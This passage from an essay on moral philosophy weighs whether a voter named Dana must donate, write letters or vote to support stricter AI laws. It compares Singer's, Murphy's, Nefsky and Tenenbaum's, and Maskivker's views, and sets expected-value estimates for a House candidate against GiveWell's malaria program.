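The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks this is unfair to people who are already helping. In the 2000 book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy argues that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Suppose a campaign for better AI laws would be fully funded if a million supporters each gave half a percent of their income, which is $250 for Dana, but only 20,000 of them give. Singer would see the shortfall as a reason for Dana to give more, but Murphy would say she still owes $250. Maskivker sets a similar limit in *Voting as a Duty of Common Pursuit*. People should recycle their own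 trash, but they don't have to recycle their neighbors' too.

Murphy's limit, that no one must do more than their fair share, seems right for recycling but wrong for emergencies. Suppose six children are drowning near a beach, and any of the fifty adults there could rescue a child. Each adult's fair share is less than an eighth of a rescue. But if 49 of them do nothing, the other must swim out, and it is hard to believe that she may stop after saving one child and let the next drown. The limit is also hard to apply to AI policy, because nobody knows how much money a campaign needs when its opponents are raising money too.

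### Is a donation like the pond?

Many philosophers agree that you must save a drowning child but deny that every dinner out is a serious wrong. In Campbell and Torpman's collection, Nefsky and Sergio Tenenbaum argue that the usual explanations assume what they are supposed to prove. For example, Samuel Scheffler thinks people may give their own interests extra weight. But that extra weight can't justify keeping your shoes dry while a child drowns. If a donation also saves a life for the price of some shoes, the extra weight can't excuse you from donating either.

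Other philosophers say that you rarely come across a child drowning in a pond, whereas charities ask for money constantly, and saying yes every time would take over your life. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that if a donation is like rescuing the child, chances to make such rescues are common. Karen Stohr argues that leaving the child to drown would show indifference, while skipping one donation doesn't if you help at other times. But if that donation would have saved someone, it is unclear why skipping it doesn't show indifference too.

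Nefsky and Tenenbaum argue that a single donation typically doesn't save a life. Doctors Without Borders plans around the budget it expects, so another $100 probably won't change much of what it does after an earthquake. On their view, giving is more like joining a rescue that already has plenty of strong swimmers, when you can tell that your help won't affect who survives. Joining in would be good, but you may leave to meet a friend. Helping is therefore usually an imperfect duty, which means that people can choose when and how to help as long as they do enough over time.

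They also argue that a small gift could backfire. A fundraiser who reaches the day's target because of your $50 might stop early and miss a much larger donor. They see no reason to think this is less likely than the $50 saving a life.

This seems wrong for some charities. GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, supported a program in Borno, Nigeria, that gives children malaria medicine for $6 each. With another $300, a program like that could treat about 50 more children. The gift might lead a fundraiser to stop work early, but there is no reason to expect that to cancel out 50 courses of medicine.

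Nefsky and Tenenbaum have a better argument, which works even if a donation has a small chance of saving someone. You don't have to carry a defibrillator everywhere, even a cheap one, though it might save a stranger someday. They think you would have to wade in for a child who has probably already drowned, because you would be trying to save that particular child. Dana's letters and donations are more like carrying a defibrillator.

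Their view gives Dana plenty of discretion, but they don't say how much is enough, only that the duty to give may be quite demanding.

### May she give to global health instead?

If Dana can choose how to help, she can apparently send her $300 to Borno and ignore AI policy. One argument against this is that she is a citizen of the country where many of the largest AI developers are based, so she can press its government in ways that a parent in Borno can't. Timing also matters, because a letter sent in 2030 can't improve a bill passed in 2027.

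But those are reasons to take part in politics generally. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* lists $53 million in grants to meet urgent needs after governments cut foreign aid, so a letter to Congress about aid could be as urgent as one about AI. If Dana has a special reason to act on AI policy, it is probably how much is at stake.

Maskivker thinks voting, at least, isn't optional. Suppose a storm damages your friend's home and she needs somewhere to stay for a few days. You have room, but you offer to pay for a writing tutor instead, or you give the money to Oxfam. Both are good, but neither excuses you from hosting her. Maskivker calls this moral inescapability and compares it to John Locke's point that we don't have to comfort people in distress all the time, but we do when the occasion arises.

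Maskivker thinks elections are such an occasion. They are the only way to put a government legally in office, and governments affect everyone's safety, income and health. Voters don't have to organize anything themselves. Casting an informed vote is usually easy, so people have to do it even if they do other good works, unless something more important comes up, such as caring for a sick relative.

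An obvious objection is that Dana should spend her time where it does the most good. If she works an extra hour for $25 and donates the money to a program that saves a life for every $3,500, she can expect to save 1/140 of a life. In a very safe district, an hour spent voting was worth about three cents in better AI policy. Maskivker replies that morality doesn't always require the best possible act, and that most charitable giving also depends on many people acting together.

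That reply is reasonable, but the storm example has the same problem that Nefsky and Tenenbaum find in the pond example. Your friend may have nowhere to sleep unless you help, whereas Dana's district will elect someone whether or not she votes. If 200,000 neighbors had already offered your friend a bed, offering another would be kind, but few people would call it wrong not to.

Maskivker also imagines six train passengers who see a man beating someone. It would take five of them to stop him. None has a better excuse than the others for staying seated, so all six should act. That reasoning makes sense with six passengers, since the rescue fails if two of them hesitate, but it is much less convincing with 200,000.

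In practice, though, Dana can usually vote and still send the $300. Hardly anyone who skips an election spends the hour earning money for malaria medicine. Maskivker's argument works best as a reply to people who use their other good works as an excuse for not voting. It doesn't show that anyone has to donate to a campaign or write letters, since those have no equivalent of election day.

### A life for $22

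Some supporters of stricter AI rules have a more direct argument for donating. It multiplies two of Neyman's estimates: the roughly 0.01 percentage points that $3,500 would add to Bores's chance of winning, from April's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, and the 1 in 5,000 cut in the risk of an existential catastrophe if he won. If that catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, the expected number of lives saved is

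1/10,000 × 1/5,000 × 8 billion = 160

That is about $22 per life. Anyone who also counted future generations would get a much lower price.

GiveWell estimated that its March 2024 grant to the Borno program would save lives for around $3,500 each. In its 2025 reporting year, it directed $427 million to programs it expects to save about 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 per life. The true average cost is probably lower, because the $427 million includes grants not mainly meant to prevent deaths, and GiveWell didn't count any lives those grants might save.

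On these figures, a donation to Bores looked about 160 times as good as one for malaria medicine. By Singer's principle, Dana could hardly justify buying a sandwich instead of donating the money. But the result depends on a guess about how much one House member would change the risk of extinction.

| How much a win cuts extinction risk | Expected lives saved by $3,500 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
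| 1 in 5,000 (Neyman's guess) | 160 | $22 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 16 | $219 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 1 | $3,500 |
| 1 in 5 million | 0.16 | $21,875 |

If the guess is 1,000 times too high, as in the bottom row, funding malaria medicine does about six times as much good as donating to Bores. The two do equal good if the guess is 160 times too high.

There is reason to think it is much too high. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an essay by a donor who gave him the legal maximum, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1 in 50. If that is right, Neyman's guess implies that electing one member of the House would remove 1% of the danger. Neyman did expect Bores to have a lot of influence on House Democrats' AI priorities and perhaps to reach higher office. Even so, 1% is a lot for one member, especially when the alternative was Lasher, who held similar views. Someone who thinks Bores's laws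 would do more harm than good would make the 160 negative.

GiveWell (2026) calls its figures extremely rough and warns people not to take them literally. But it can start from studies of how well a medicine works, then ask whether a program will do as well as the studies suggest. Nobody has done similar studies of how much electing a legislator reduces the risk of human extinction.

### Should a 1 in 50 million chance decide?

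Doubting Neyman's guess doesn't get rid of the problem, because when the stakes are this large, even a small chance that it is right can outweigh everything else. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 1% chance that Neyman is right and a 99% chance that electing Bores would have no effect on extinction. The expected cost per life saved is then about $2,200, still less than for malaria medicine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took expected value reasoning to an extreme in a story about a mugger who has no weapon. The mugger promises to come back tomorrow and give the victim an astronomical number of happy days in exchange for his wallet. The victim doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the offer until even a minuscule chance that he is honest seems worth a wallet. Something has gone wrong if expected value reasoning requires the victim to hand it over.

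Barnett considers a similar worry about voting in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, and admits to sometimes feeling that a vote in a large election is pointless. Barnett replies that even if we may ignore tiny chances, voting often has a positive expected value, contrary to what most philosophers thought. Barnett also takes from Parfit the reply that ignoring tiny chances leads to disaster. Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If there were 100 reactors with 1,000 parts each, and each part had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days.

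This is a good argument for taking small chances seriously when many people face them. It applies to votes, and also to the 1 in 10,000 chance that $3,500 would put Bores in Congress. If donors made 10,000 gifts like that in different close races, they could expect to change about one result.

The 1 in 5,000 figure is harder to defend, because it isn't based on anything like a test of a reactor part. Neyman could have written 1 in 500,000 without contradicting any evidence. A donor who picks the best of dozens of rough estimates will also tend to pick one with a large error in its favor, so an option that looks 160 times as good as malaria medicine deserves extra suspicion. GiveWell doesn't rely only on its cost estimates and also considers an organization's track record.

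Dana can therefore reasonably give the guess some weight without letting it decide everything. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility had a good reason to donate to Bores, but it is much harder to show that someone who sent the money to Borno did anything wrong.

### Donations on the public record

Political donations can also hurt a donor's career. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* warns that US donations are public, and that a gift to one party may look bad to someone hiring for a government job when the other party is in power. Several people in AI governance told its author that others had accidentally ruled themselves out of policy jobs by giving less than $10. These accounts are secondhand and don't show how often this happens, but such a small gift hardly seems worth the risk.

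Suppose a student has a 1 in 20 chance of getting a policy job in which she would do $2 million worth of good, and that a donation on her record would cut that chance by a tenth. The expected loss is

1/20 × 1/10 × $2 million = $10,000

The loss is about the same whether she gives $10 or $3,500, because either gift appears in the public record. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* therefore advises people who would give less than $500 a year not to donate. It advises students who are undecided about their careers, and people who might work in a Republican administration, not to donate unless they would give at least $10,000 over two years and meet other conditions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared the essay in October 2025, thinks the benefits of large donations outweigh the personal drawbacks for almost everyone.

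Dana doesn't want a government job, so a record of her $300 donation would probably do her very little harm. The student could volunteer or write letters instead, which wouldn't put her name in the donation records. Even Singer could agree that the student shouldn't donate, since the $10,000 is a loss to other people as well as to her.

### Three people in 2028

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco earns $400,000 and could give away $100,000 without much hardship. Dana's colleague with the green card, who can donate but can't vote, has the same income and free time as Dana. The table shows what each view would require of all three in 2028, using the invented fair share of half a percent of income.

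| View | Dana, in a safe seat | The engineer | Dana's colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | $300, most of her free hours, and then her small luxuries | At least $100,000 | The same as Dana |
| Murphy | $250 | $2,000 | $250 |
| Nefsky and Tenenbaum | Enough over the years, but perhaps nothing in 2028 | The same, unless something major depends on him | The same as Dana |
| Maskivker | An informed vote | An informed vote | Nothing on election day |

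Singer's row leaves open where the engineer's $100,000 should go. At $3,500 per life, it would save about 29 people from malaria. He should give it to AI campaigns instead only if he has good reason to think they would do more good, and a figure like $22 per life isn't reason enough by itself. Murphy would let him stop at $2,000 even if hardly anyone else gave, which seems too lenient for someone who could spare fifty times that.

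Maskivker's argument is narrow. It does not apply to the colleague because she can't vote, even though she has as much time as Dana and the same laws will bind her. She could still phone voters or write to the senators who represent her state. If she worries about how a donation would look when she applies for citizenship, she has a good reason to give time instead of money.

The engineer may also learn things that Dana and her colleague can't. Suppose he finds a dangerous fault in a model that nobody will fix unless he reports it. Nefsky and Tenenbaum's latitude no longer applies, because something major depends on one person, as it does at the pond. He should check that he is right and choose carefully whom to tell, but sending another $100,000 to Borno can't make up for keeping quiet.
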